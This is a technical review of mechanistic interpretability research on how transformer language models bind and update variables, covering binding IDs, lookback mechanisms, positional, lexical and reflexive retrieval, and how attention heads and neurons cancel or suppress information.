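Suppose "duck" is (1, 0, 0, 0) and "capybara" is (0, 1, 0, 0). Let $A$ act on the animal on top and leave its vector unchanged, and let $B$ act on the animal underneath and swap the first two entries of its vector with the last two. The sum $r = A \cdot \text{duck} + B \cdot \text{capybara}$ represents a duck on a capybara and equals (1, 0, 0, 1), while a capybara on a duck gives (0, 1, 1, 0). Adding the animal vectors without $A$ and $B$ gives (1, 1, 0, 0) for both scenes. A later component can detect a duck on top by measuring how far $r$ points in the direction $A \cdot \text{duck}$.

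The two roles have separate dimensions here, but they could also share the same ones. If $A$ and $B$ are random rotations of a space with hundreds of dimensions, the directions for one role are nearly perpendicular to those for the other, so both roles can be stored in superposition. This increases interference, because the number of possible features doubles.

Attention heads do something similar. A previous-token head adds $W_O W_V x_{i-1}$ to the vector $x_i$, which gives a sum of the form $x + Ay$. The main difference is that a head's matrix has low rank, so it can copy only part of $y$.

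Matrix binding answers one of Fodor and Pylyshyn's objections to features such as Mary-as-lover and Mary-as-loved. These features are no longer unrelated primitives, because the same two matrices produce them for every person. But it does not answer the objection about several facts at once. The sum

$$A \cdot \text{John} + B \cdot \text{Mary} + A \cdot \text{Bill} + B \cdot \text{Sally}$$

fits a world in which John loves Mary and Bill loves Sally, and it fits one in which John loves Sally and Bill loves Mary equally well. The network would need further matrices to keep the two facts apart.

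Tensor products, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990, solve this problem by multiplying the items. The pair $(x, y)$ becomes the matrix

$$r = x y^\top$$

which contains the product of every entry of $x$ with every entry of $y$. Write $j$, $m$, $b$ and $s$ for the vectors of John, Mary, Bill and Sally. The two worlds then differ by

$$(j m^\top + b s^\top) - (j s^\top + b m^\top) = (j - b)(m - s)^\top$$

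which is zero only if John and Bill, or Mary and Sally, have the same vector. To find out who loves Mary in the first world, one multiplies by her vector:

$$(j m^\top + b s^\top)\, m = j\,(m^\top m) + b\,(s^\top m)$$

If $m$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to $s$, the result is exactly $j$.

A drawback of tensor products is their size. The product of two 768-dimensional vectors has 589,824 entries, so later researchers compressed it back to 768, which lost some accuracy. Wattenberg and Viégas find it less obvious how a deep network would implement tensor products than how it would implement matrix binding, and they cite mixed evidence that networks use tensor products. A study of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, found little sign of tensor products, while another study found related structures in recurrent networks, an older design for processing sequences.

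### Echo features

If a model uses matrix binding, a sparse autoencoder should find many concepts more than once. Suppose single items have the features $v_1, \dots, v_m$, and a layer contains vectors of the form $z = x + Ay$. Each of these vectors is a sparse sum of directions from a list twice as long:

$$v_1, \dots, v_m,\; Av_1, \dots, Av_m$$

Nothing in the autoencoder's training identifies $v_i$ and $Av_i$ as the same concept, so it will probably learn a separate feature for each. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features and describe the prediction as conjectural.

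Echo features could also mislead researchers who want to change a model's behaviour. Suppose a toxic word has the feature $v_\text{tox}$ at its own position, and a previous-token head writes $Av_\text{tox}$ at the next position. A probe trained there may detect toxicity very well by reading $Av_\text{tox}$, but subtracting $Av_\text{tox}$ might have little effect on the model's behaviour, because later layers may respond mostly to $v_\text{tox}$.

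Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, found that Qwen3-32B, an open model, holds the traits of the current character and the previous one at the same time, in different codes. They used 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters in turn. Every description took four sentences and implied one of 15 traits, such as patience or honesty. The researchers then trained a probe with four classifiers, which learned which classifier to use for which character at each position. One classifier came to specialise in the current character and another in the previous one. While the model reads about Mark, for example, its vectors also contain the trait of George, who came just before.

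The weights of the two classifiers were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.11), which fits the idea of an echo but not its simplest version, in which $A$ is a rotation. A rotation preserves the angles between features, so traits with similar directions in one code should also have similar directions in the other, but the correlation between the two patterns of similarity was only 0.34. Fifteen traits are too few to rule out a more general matrix, because in a space with thousands of dimensions some matrix can almost always turn one set of 15 directions into another. Fitting the matrix to some traits and testing it on the rest would be more informative.

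The model also uses the two codes for different purposes. The code for the previous character helps it answer who came after Alice in the story. The model does not use this code to answer whether anyone in the story is tall, although a probe can read the answer from it. Wattenberg and Viégas expected this kind of gap between predicting and controlling behaviour.

### Binding IDs

A Transformer doesn't have to fit a whole arrangement into one vector, because it keeps a vector for every token and can use attention to get from one to another. The vector at token *i* could contain a pointer, which is a transformed copy of the position $p_j$ of another token:

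$$r = t_i + A_r\, p_j$$

Alternatively, two tokens could carry the same label, as matching records in a database do. Two tokens then belong together if

$$A_\text{id}\, t_i \approx A_\text{id}\, t_j$$

where $A_\text{id}$ extracts the part of each vector that serves as the label.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found labels of this kind, which they call binding IDs. Their main task tells the model that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, then asks for the city where one of them lives. They proposed that the model represents the *k*-th person $e$ and the *k*-th country $a$ as

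$$f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

so that each vector is the sum of a content and an ID. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose ID matches his.

If this is right, swapping the IDs should change which items are paired without changing the items themselves. To test this in LLaMA-30b, the researchers estimated the difference $b_A(1) - b_A(0)$ (counting from zero) by averaging over 500 samples. They then added it to the vectors at "France" and subtracted it from those at "Thailand". They also swapped the IDs of the people, both alone and together with those of the countries. The table gives the accuracy of the answers, judged by the original text.

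| IDs exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

After one exchange, the model put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. After both exchanges, the IDs matched again and the model answered correctly again, so the interventions had not simply damaged the vectors. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

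The IDs also work across tasks. With three pairs in the text, the researchers replaced a task's IDs with IDs from another task. Accuracy was 0.88 with the task's own IDs, 0.80 with IDs from a task about people's favourite foods, and 0.71 with IDs from one about coloured shapes. Chance was 0.33. At least the larger models, where the interventions worked best, therefore use the same operation for different contents.

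Unlike the symbols in a program, binding IDs can be more or less alike. When Feng and Steinhardt moved two IDs close together, the model could no longer tell the pairs apart. Models also don't always use binding IDs. In a multiple-choice task, a 13-billion-parameter model seemed to store each answer's letter together with its text, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding.

### Order as an address

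Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that the ID mostly encodes order. They gave Llama-2-7B lists of seven objects in seven boxes, such as coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. In the middle layers, the vectors for the boxes lay along a line from the first to the last. The researchers then asked the model what Box Z contained while moving the box's vector along this line. One step changed the answer from "coffee" to "stone", and two steps changed it to "map". The steps did not always match the list exactly, as the third gave "map" again and the fourth skipped an item.

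The line encodes an item's place in the list, not its position in the text. When the researchers put filler words of different lengths before the list, the value along the line hardly correlated with the number of added tokens. This is compatible with an experiment by Feng and Steinhardt, who found that exchanging the apparent positions of two items barely affected the model's answers. They exchanged the positions after the model had already computed the vectors, so any order labels in those vectors stayed the same.

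The order labels do not depend on a relation between the items. They were almost as clear when the text mentioned an apple and then, elsewhere, Box E, without saying that one contained the other. A matching label therefore means something like "second object, second box". The model can use these labels to pair items, but it must get the information that they belong together from somewhere else.

Most texts also contain several facts about each person. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) studied texts that say, for example, where Sean and Jose were born and where they live now. In Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the vectors for the places formed a rough grid, with one direction for the person and another for the relation. To make the models use both, the researchers asked which place is to Jose as Perm is to Sean. Sean lives in Perm,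 so the correct answer is the place where Jose lives. Shifting the vector at "Perm" along the relation direction, to change the relation but not the person, lowered the score of the original answer and raised the score of the answer for the next relation.

These coordinates reflect more than order, because relations with similar meanings had similar coordinates. The grid's position also varies with the kind of text. A projection fitted to one subject often worked less well on another until the researchers shifted the vectors. Some improvement was to be expected, though, because they calculated a separate shift for each cell. The texts were also synthetic.

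The grid seems to reflect the content of a text more than familiar associations. In one test, the text implied that a CEO was female and a nurse male, or the reverse. The researchers could identify the right person from the vector at "female" 95% of the time when the text fitted the stereotype and 94% of the time when it did not.

### Looking back for the answer

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how a model gets from order labels to an answer. In the paper's stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink. For example, Bob fills one with beer, and then Carla fills another with coffee. The model has to answer a question about what one character believes a container holds.

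The model keeps track of which item belongs with which using a mechanism the paper calls a lookback. It copies a label to two tokens. The copy at the earlier token is an address, stored next to some content called the payload, and the copy at the later token is a pointer. An attention head forms its query from the pointer and its key from the address. When the query and key match, the head moves the payload to the later token.

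Llama-3-70B uses two lookbacks in a row. At "coffee", it stores the order labels of Carla and her container as the address and the drink's order label as the payload. When the question mentions Carla and the container, the model copies their labels to the last token and uses them to retrieve the drink's label, "second". It then uses this label as the pointer for the next lookback, which retrieves "coffee".

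To test this account, Prakash and colleagues replaced the vector at the last token with the one from another story. In that story, Carla came first and filled her container with tea, so the correct answer was the first drink. If the patched vector already contained the answer, the model should output "tea". If it contained only the label "first", the model should output the first drink in the original story, "beer", which is not the correct answer to either story's question. Patching between layers 34 and 52 consistently produced "beer". Patching after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases.

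When a story stated that one character could see the other, the model used another lookback to retrieve information about the character being watched. All the stories had only two characters. The researchers selected cases that the model answered correctly, so the experiments explain successful answers but provide little evidence about when the mechanism fails.

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) likewise concludes that models look up a binding when they need it rather than keeping it in a permanent slot. Its test gave each of two objects a real colour and a colour in a painting. At an object's token, a probe could read that object's colours only slightly better than the other object's. The advantage was 0.07 in a Qwen model and 0.09 in a Pythia model, and it disappeared within about 16 filler sentences.

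### Three ways to retrieve an item

Most of this evidence comes from short lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) used lists of up to 20 groups of items and found that models combine three mechanisms. For example, a model might read that Tim, the fourth person in a list, loves tea, and then be asked what Tim loves.

- The positional mechanism works out that Tim is in the fourth group and retrieves the food or drink from that group.
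- The lexical mechanism carries the word "Tim" forward and retrieves the item that goes with it.
- The reflexive mechanism carries a pointer to "tea" itself and retrieves the word it points to.

The reflexive mechanism helps the model answer questions such as "Who loves tea?" after reading "Tim loves tea". Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vector at "Tim" cannot contain the later word "tea", and the model cannot search for a name with "tea" attached to it. Instead, it can store a pointer to "Tim" at the first "tea". The "tea" in the question picks up this pointer and passes it to the last token, which uses it to find "Tim".

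All three mechanisms normally lead to the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a pair of texts in which each mechanism would lead to a different answer.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? |
| Source of the patch | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? |

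They ran the model on the original text but replaced the vector at the last token with the one from the other text, at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer. The patched vector contains three signals, and each selects a different word from the original text:

| Mechanism | Signal in the patched vector | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second group | jam |
| Lexical | The word "Ann" | ale |
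| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| No effect of the patch | None | tea |

The answer "pie" is ambiguous because the patched vector might already contain the answer to the source text's question. To test this, the researchers changed "pie" in the source text to "cod", which does not occur in the original text. If the vector contained the answer, the model should have output "cod", but it did not. It did output "cod" when they patched one layer later, after retrieval. Before retrieval, the vector must therefore contain a pointer, which the model cannot use to retrieve a word that is missing from the original text.

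The researchers tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two tasks. They tested two of these models on all ten tasks, which included matching musicians with instruments and drivers with vehicles. The pattern was similar across models and tasks. When the list had 20 groups, the positional mechanism largely determined the answer for groups at the beginning and end. For groups in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers in Gemma-2-2b, the model they studied most closely. The lexical mechanism contributed most when the question asked for the last item in a group, and the reflexive mechanism contributed most when it asked for the first.

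Many of the remaining answers came from groups near the one the positional signal indicated, so this signal is less precise than the other two. The 20% does not measure the model's accuracy, because the patch deliberately makes the mechanisms indicate different answers. When the researchers made the positional signal agree with one of the others, the model consistently gave the answer both indicated.

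Gur-Arieh and colleagues then described the mixture with a formula. The score of the item in group *i* is

$$Y_i = w_\text{pos}\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\right) + w_\text{lex}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_\text{ref}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals select. The positional term is a bell curve, $\mathcal{N}$, whose width depends on the place in the list. Each of the other two terms raises the score of a single group. With 20 groups, the formula has 44 adjustable numbers. The researchers fitted them to 70% of the 8,000 possible combinations of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ and used the rest for validation and testing.

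The formula's predicted probabilities scored 0.95 against Gemma-2-2b's on a measure of similarity between distributions that runs from 0 to 1. The paper reports this as 95% agreement, which does not mean that the formula predicts 95% of individual answers. A model with only an exact positional mechanism scored 0.44, below the 0.50 scored by giving all 20 answers the same probability. A model with all three mechanisms, but with the positional one made exact, scored about 0.85, so the blur in the positional mechanism also improves the fit.

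Lee and colleagues used their method for splitting up queries and keys to locate binding features in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. In their toy model, a single attention head that had to match two variables at once represented them in superposition when it had too few dimensions for both. How often this happens in large models is still unknown.

### What the mixture means for systematicity

The positional mechanism comes closest to a pointer in a program, because it ignores the content of the group it selects. Unlike a program, though, these models cannot find the tenth entry in a list as reliably as the second by position alone. In the two models tested with 3 to 20 groups, the positional mechanism got worse at finding middle groups as the list grew. Probes were also less able to distinguish the middle groups. GPT-2's position signal for lists of objects likewise broke down when the lists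 got long, so this may be a general weakness of encoding order in a continuous space.

The lexical and reflexive mechanisms depend on content, but they work on arbitrary pairs rather than memorised ones, much as a program can look up any name in a dictionary it has just built. All three mechanisms are therefore reusable, at least for the common words in these tests. A model that combines them can answer correctly where its positional mechanism alone would fail.

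Fodor and Pylyshyn might still object that this mixture of mechanisms allows a model to have one of two related abilities without the other. Working out what Ann loves and who loves ale should draw on the same knowledge, but the first relies more on the lexical mechanism and the second on the reflexive one. Gur-Arieh and colleagues showed that one ability can fail without the other in a task about objects in boxes. When they stopped the word in the question from attending to its earlier occurrence and the token after it, accuracy on questions that rely on the reflexive mechanism fell to 6%. For questions that ask for the second item, accuracy stayed at 90% even when they stopped the word from attending to any of the items. Without these interventions, models can answer both kinds of question, but this seems to be because training produced both mechanisms, not because one ability guarantees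 the other.

The balance between the mechanisms also depends on text length. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted up to 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened, and the positional signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. The researchers suggest this could help explain why models tend to overlook information in the middle of long texts.

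These experiments also leave part of the original problem open. In the tasks used by Feng and Steinhardt and by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, items in different roles are different kinds of things, such as people and countries, or people and foods. People live in countries and not the reverse, so a model only has to work out which items go together. With a duck and a capybara, it also has to work out which one is on top, and a shared ID or group number does not encode that.

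Some sentences require a model to attach two bindings to one token. Bogdan and Lindsey used sentences like "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food", in which "food" belongs with both people and both verbs. A second sentence swapped the people and replaced food with drinks, and the model had to say what Bob prepares. Capable models such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o struggled, and the open models in the study performed near chance. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could do it. The researchers suggest that these newer models either make better use of the code for the previous character or get around its limits another way.

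## Do models delete information they no longer need?

When a program assigns a new value to a variable, the old value disappears. Most research on binding uses texts in which the facts don't change. If Alice lives in Paris at the start, she still lives there when the model is asked about her. But ordinary texts report changes, and a model that handles facts the way a program handles variables would need a way to discard outdated facts. It might also discard its own intermediate results to reduce interference between features.

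Papers use words such as "delete", "erase", "suppress" and "remove" for at least four processes, which have little in common.

| Process | Example | What happens to the information |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | A component reads what an earlier one wrote to the residual stream and adds its negative | It disappears from that vector, though copies may remain elsewhere |
| Suppression | A head lowers the score of a word that the model was about to repeat | The word stays in the text and in the vector at its position |
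| Ignoring | A head gives a position almost no attention | Nothing changes at that position, and other heads can still read it |
| Removal from a scene | The text says that somebody took a hat out of a box | The model should stop listing the hat among the contents of the box |

The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small let the model ignore information without deleting it. They steer the name-mover heads away from the repeated name but leave the vector at that name unchanged. The same mechanism works whatever the repeated name is, so it is a reusable way of ignoring an item, at least in short lists.

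### Why a Transformer cannot overwrite

Each component adds its output to the vector that it reads:

$$x' = x + f(x)$$

Suppose part of $x$ contains $a$ and the model needs $b$ there instead. A component can only add to $x$, so writing $b$ gives $a + b$. To leave only $b$, the component has to write $b - a$, which requires reading $a$ first. A program, by contrast, can assign a new value to a variable without reading the old one.

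A model whose residual stream had enough dimensions would never have to delete anything. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) compares a Transformer to a simple program in which each layer fills new entries of the vector and no entry is ever set twice. Trained models have far fewer dimensions than this would require. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so, as Elhage and colleagues point out, the neurons that have written to the stream by halfway through a 50-layer model outnumber its dimensions 100 to 1.

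A single neuron can perform a cancellation. Let $w$ be a direction of length 1, and suppose that the neuron reads along $w$ and writes along $-w$:

$$x' = x - \text{ReLU}(w \cdot x)\, w$$

The amount of $w$ in the new vector is

$$w \cdot x' = w \cdot x - \text{ReLU}(w \cdot x) = \min(w \cdot x,\, 0)$$

If the feature had a strength of 3, it now has a strength of 0, and everything perpendicular to $w$ is unchanged. Features that overlap with $w$ weaken slightly, so one with a dot product of 0.2 with $w$ and a strength of 1 drops to 0.96. An attention head can do the same if it attends to its own position and its OV matrix has an eigenvalue of −1 for the direction $w$, because it then adds the negative of what it reads along $w$.

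In 2021, Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads delete information. The neurons had nearly opposite input and output weights, and the heads attended mainly to the present token and had large negative eigenvalues. They suggested that these components manage memory by clearing space for later layers. They also noted that the components might delete information only under certain conditions, but they did not test either idea.

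Neither device can change the vectors at earlier positions. When a model processes "Remove the hat", it cannot cancel "hat" in the vectors of an earlier sentence. It can only write new information that may affect later positions.

Designers can also build an erase operation into the architecture. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, used the update

$$D_\ell = D_{\ell-1} - \beta^e_\ell \odot (k_\ell^\top D_{\ell-1})\,k_\ell + \beta^w_\ell \odot g(y_\ell)$$

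where the middle term erases whatever the vector $D$ contains along a learned direction $k_\ell$, and the last term writes the layer's new content. The learned gates $\beta^e$ and $\beta^w$ control how much it erases and writes. With the erase gate closed, the write gate fully open and $g$ leaving its input unchanged, this is ordinary addition. At 160 and 290 million parameters, models with this operation predicted text about as well as standard ones. The lack of an erase operation may therefore not be a serious handicap at this size. The evidence is weak, though, because the experiment had a different purpose. Vemula compared models at matched loss and also gave the altered ones a second stream that layers could add to but not erase.

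### Six heads that cancel a seventh

The clearest case of cancellation comes from GELU-4L, a language model with four layers, eight attention heads per layer and 512 dimensions. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) defines erasure as occurring when a component writes to the residual stream, later components use that output, and another component then reads it and writes the negative of that output.

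To follow a component's output $b$ through the model, they measured how much of it a later vector $a$ still contains:

$$\text{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

The projection ratio is the dot product of the residual stream with a head's output $b$, divided by the dot product of $b$ with itself. If the head writes $b$ = (2, 0) and the stream then contains (2, 3), the ratio is 4/4, or 1. If another component adds (−1.8, 0), the ratio falls to 0.1. The same ratio computed on a component's output alone is negative if the component erases $b$, and here it is −0.9.

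On 300 samples of the training data, the output of one head in the first layer stayed almost fully present through the second layer. In the third layer, six of the eight attention heads consistently wrote in the opposite direction, and together they typically removed 90.7% of the first head's output. In a quarter of cases they removed 70% or less, and in another quarter they subtracted at least 13% more than the first head had written.

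The six heads might have written in this direction for an unrelated reason. Janiak and colleagues therefore subtracted the first head's output from the input that the six heads use to form their values, and changed nothing else. The projection ratio after the third layer's attention heads was 0.91, compared with 0.12 in the normal run. The six heads evidently read the first head's output and cancel it, which is V-composition with a negative sign.

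The experiments show that one head writes information and six others erase it. They don't identify anything that uses the information in between, so it is unclear whether the model deletes it because it is no longer needed. When the researchers fed the first head unrelated text, its apparent effect on the scores of several words hardly changed. The six heads may therefore be removing something close to a constant, in which case we would learn little from them about how a model clears a variable. Janiak and colleagues also stress that this evidence covers the output of only one head in one small model.

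### How erasure misleads researchers

In direct logit attribution, a researcher multiplies a component's output by the model's final matrix to see which words that output makes more likely. This takes much less compute than running the model again with parts of it changed. But the calculation skips the layers between the component and the final matrix, so the result can be misleading if one of those layers removes the output.

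If a head adds 2 to the score of "bottom" and a later head cancels 1.8 of it, the later head may only be clearing away a vector that happened to point in the direction of "bottom" and had nothing to do with the prediction. Direct logit attribution would still suggest that the first head promotes "bottom" as the prediction and the later one suppresses it.

This happens in GELU-4L, where Janiak and colleagues calculated how much the writing head and the erasing heads contributed to the difference in score between the model's two most likely next words. For the erasing heads, they counted only the part that depends on reading the writing head's output. The two contributions had a correlation of −0.70, and on average the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the writing head's apparent effect.

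They then built prompts designed to fool the method. One describes something in a cupboard and ends with "either on the top or on the", which the model correctly continues with "bottom". According to direct logit attribution, the writing head increases the model's preference for "bottom" over "top". If so, this effect should disappear when the head no longer has access to the sentence. The researchers replaced the head's input with 300 unrelated texts, and its measured contribution stayed the same. The result was similar for three other prompts, including one about a university in Michigan that continues with "State". For other heads with high scores, the same replacement changed the contribution drastically, as expected if they use the text.

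Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over varied prompts with different correct answers, so that accidental effects cancel out, and checking the results with activation patching. Their case also means that some of the heads with the largest direct effects may play no part in the task.

### Cancellation in larger models

Nobody seems to have traced a comparable set of erasing heads in a large model. The more recent evidence concerns MLP neurons, and most of it comes from comparing the direction a neuron reads with the direction it writes.

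Neurons in many current models are gated, which means that they read two directions and multiply the results. Their output is

$$\text{Swish}(w_\text{gate} \cdot x)\,(w_\text{in} \cdot x)\,w_\text{out}$$

where Swish is a smooth relative of the ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, measured the angle between $w_\text{in}$ and $w_\text{out}$ in 12 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. In every model, the typical neuron in the early and middle layers wrote somewhat in the direction that it read, which strengthens what is already there. Only towards the end did the typical neuron write against it. In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of all neurons wrote along one of the directions that they read, and more than 80% of these belonged to a single strengthening type.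 Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the late, opposed neurons sharpen the prediction by removing attributes that the next word does not need. They had not yet tested this by ablation.

One of their examples shows how hard it is to read a neuron's function from its weights. A neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B has output weights that point against the direction for "again". It is often strongly active where the next word is "meanwhile" or "instead", and may keep the model from choosing the similar word "again". But where "again" is a plausible next word, such as after "once", the neuron's gate can be slightly negative, which makes the neuron strengthen "again".

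Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, found much more opposition. They trained models of up to 405 million parameters with ungated neurons. In the largest model, 83% of the neurons wrote at more than 90 degrees to the direction that activated them, compared with half before training. Just 3% to 12% of a layer's neurons accounted for half of the effect's total squared strength. The opposition did not develop in models trained on the same words in random order, so it is not just a by-product of training.

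The two studies reach different results for OLMo-1B, a model with gated neurons that both include. One uses the angle between a neuron's weights and finds that the typical neuron in the early layers strengthens what it reads. Oh and colleagues average a neuron's response over real inputs and find that the strongest neurons in every layer but the last weaken what they read. The gate probably explains much of this difference. When it is nearly closed, Swish is slightly negative, so a neuron that would otherwise strengthen a direction weakens it. A neuron can therefore strengthen a feature when it is fully active and still weaken it on average.

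Oh and colleagues also tested whether later layers preserve what neurons write. They raised and lowered each neuron's activation by half and measured how the inputs to neurons in later layers changed. Four layers later, the response was about 60% of what it would have been if the residual stream had carried the contribution forward unchanged. Twelve layers later, it was about 20%. A 24-layer model therefore loses much of what its neurons write. Later components must cause the loss, but the experiment does not identify which ones. The contributions faded at the same rate for every kind of neuron, which looks more like general decay than selective deletion of results the model no longer needs.

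### Suppressing a word

Other heads lower a word's score without clearing the word from memory. In GPT-2 small, the negative name-movers do this to the correct name in the indirect-object task. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of these heads on ordinary text and found that it usually does something useful, even though its behavior seems counterproductive in the indirect-object task.

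When a model reads "All's fair in love and", its earlier components tend to predict "love", a word that has already appeared. The head forms a query from this prediction, which is present in the vector at "and". The query matches the key at "love", so the head attends there. Its OV circuit then lowers the score of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

The weights fit this account for most tokens. McDougall and colleagues tested the QK circuit with a query made only from the prediction of one token and keys each made from a single token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the best match was the predicted token itself. In the OV circuit, 84.7% of tokens were among the ten whose scores fell most when the head attended to them. Vectors in a running model carry much more than one token's information, so these figures describe an idealised case.

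To find out how much of the head's behaviour this explains, the researchers removed everything else that it does. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and from each of these they kept only the part that lowers the token's own score. Averages replaced the rest. They then measured how far the model's predictions moved from those of the intact model and compared this with the effect of replacing the head's whole direct contribution to the output:

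$$1 - \frac{\bar D_\text{only copy suppression}}{\bar D_\text{head removed}} = 76.9\%$$

Here $\bar D$ is the average divergence between the two sets of predictions. Restricting only where the head reads preserved 95.2% of its effect, and restricting only what it writes preserved 81.1%. So most of the unexplained effect is in what the head writes. The account also does not predict exactly when the head suppresses a word or how strongly.

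An erasing head in GELU-4L reads the content it subtracts from the same vector it changes. A copy-suppressing head instead responds to a prediction in one vector and reads the content to subtract from another position, so it has nothing to subtract if the predicted word does not occur in the text. Copy suppression also explains some confusing ablation results, because removing the heads that copy a word leaves the copy-suppressing head with nothing to suppress.

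Copy suppression is about as general an operation as induction. One head applies it to nearly the whole vocabulary, without needing stored facts about words like "love" or "war". But it operates on words, not on what a sentence says about them, so it would be just as active if the text had stated that love was over.

### Putting objects into boxes

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a model can keep track of objects when a text describes changes to where they are. The texts list the contents of seven boxes and then describe changes to them. For example, Box 0 holds an apple, Box 1 a peach, and Box 2 a clock and a jar. Somebody then puts a watch into Box 1, removes the jar from Box 2, and moves the apple from Box 0 to Box 1. When asked what Box 1 contains, the model should answer the peach, the watch and the apple.

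Tang and colleagues tested whether models keep a table of boxes and update it after every sentence, as a programmer probably would. They trained linear probes on the vector at the last token before the answer, mainly in CodeLlama-13B. For each of 100 objects, a global probe predicted which box contained it, or that it was in none. For objects that the text had mentioned, these probes were right less than 30% of the time, with chance at about 12%. Local probes predicted only whether an object was in the box the question was about, and they were right nearly 90% of the time, with chance at 50%. Results for Llama-3.1-70B were similar.

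The high figure for the local probes somewhat overstates their performance, because most objects are not in the box in question. The probes found 63% of the objects that were in it, and 57% of those they reported really were. For probes trained on the box numbers in the earlier sentences, these figures were only 29% and 13%. The models also did not seem to work through the changes one layer at a time, since earlier states of the box were not easier to read in earlier layers. Linear probes could miss a table encoded in a more complicated way, but the simplest reading is that the models keep no running table and instead gather the relevant information once the text specifies which box matters.

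This strategy works well for PUT, the operation that adds an object to a box. The models treat "Put the watch into Box 1" much like "The watch is in Box 1". They look up the object through order labels, as in the lookback mechanism, and the same subspaces carry these labels for both kinds of sentence. The heads that connect an object with its box are mostly different in the two cases, but the researchers could exchange one group for the other with little harm, so the models reuse the function.

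### A removal that ignores the box

Removing an object is harder this way, because the sentence that put the jar into Box 2 is still in the input when the model gathers the box's contents, so some mechanism has to exclude the jar.

Tang and colleagues first compared the scores of objects with and without a REMOVE sentence in the text. Adding the sentence raised most objects' scores, apparently because it made the model more likely to name any object. The removed object's score rose least, so the object fell in the ranking. It also fell, but less, when the question was about a box other than the one in the REMOVE sentence.

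They then trained probes to read whether a given object was in a given box, had been removed from it, or had never been there. The probes could read this at both the object and the box number in a REMOVE sentence, and more clearly at the box number. To test which of the two the model uses, they deleted everything the probes could read from the vector at each position. Deleting it at the object in early layers made the model list the removed object again, but deleting it at the box number had no effect. The model attaches a "removed" tag to the object. It also represents which box the object has left, but doesn't use that information when it answers.

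In the original test, the tag is enough because every object occurs only once, so an object that has left its box cannot be in any other. Tang and colleagues reasoned that the models should fail when this is not true, and wrote 300 texts for each of three such situations. The table gives the share of cases in which the model wrongly left the object out, and how often deleting the tag made the model include it.

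| Situation | Left out by CodeLlama-13B | Left out by Llama-3.1-70B | Brought back (13B, 70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% | 66%, 59% |
| Box 0 and Box 3 each contain a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% | 73%, 74% |
| The text removes a peach from Box 1 and then puts it into Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% | 24%, 50% |

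The researchers derived these predictions from the model's internal workings before they looked at its behaviour, and most came true. The exception was Llama-3.1-70B, which almost always listed the peach after its return, so in the larger model a later PUT can override an earlier tag. Its 50% in the last column is based on only a handful of failures. The repair rates are also somewhat optimistic, because they come from whichever layer worked best.

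CodeLlama-13B performs poorly even on the original task. After a single REMOVE, it got the first object right in about 84% of cases but the complete contents in only 32%. The explanation may therefore describe a weak strategy that better models have partly replaced. However, Tang and colleagues found signs of the same box-independent effect in most of the other models they tested, including some not trained on code. How the tag eventually lowers an object's score remains unknown. The researchers looked for a signal based on order labels, like the one for PUT, but patching it changed the answer in only about 15% of cases.

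The successful repairs show that REMOVE deletes nothing. Once the tag is gone, the model can find the object in its box again, so the original binding must still have been present. Keeping the binding would not by itself make the mechanism less compositional. A database can keep every old entry and record a removal as a new one, and it will give correct answers as long as each new entry identifies the right record and the database applies the entries in order.

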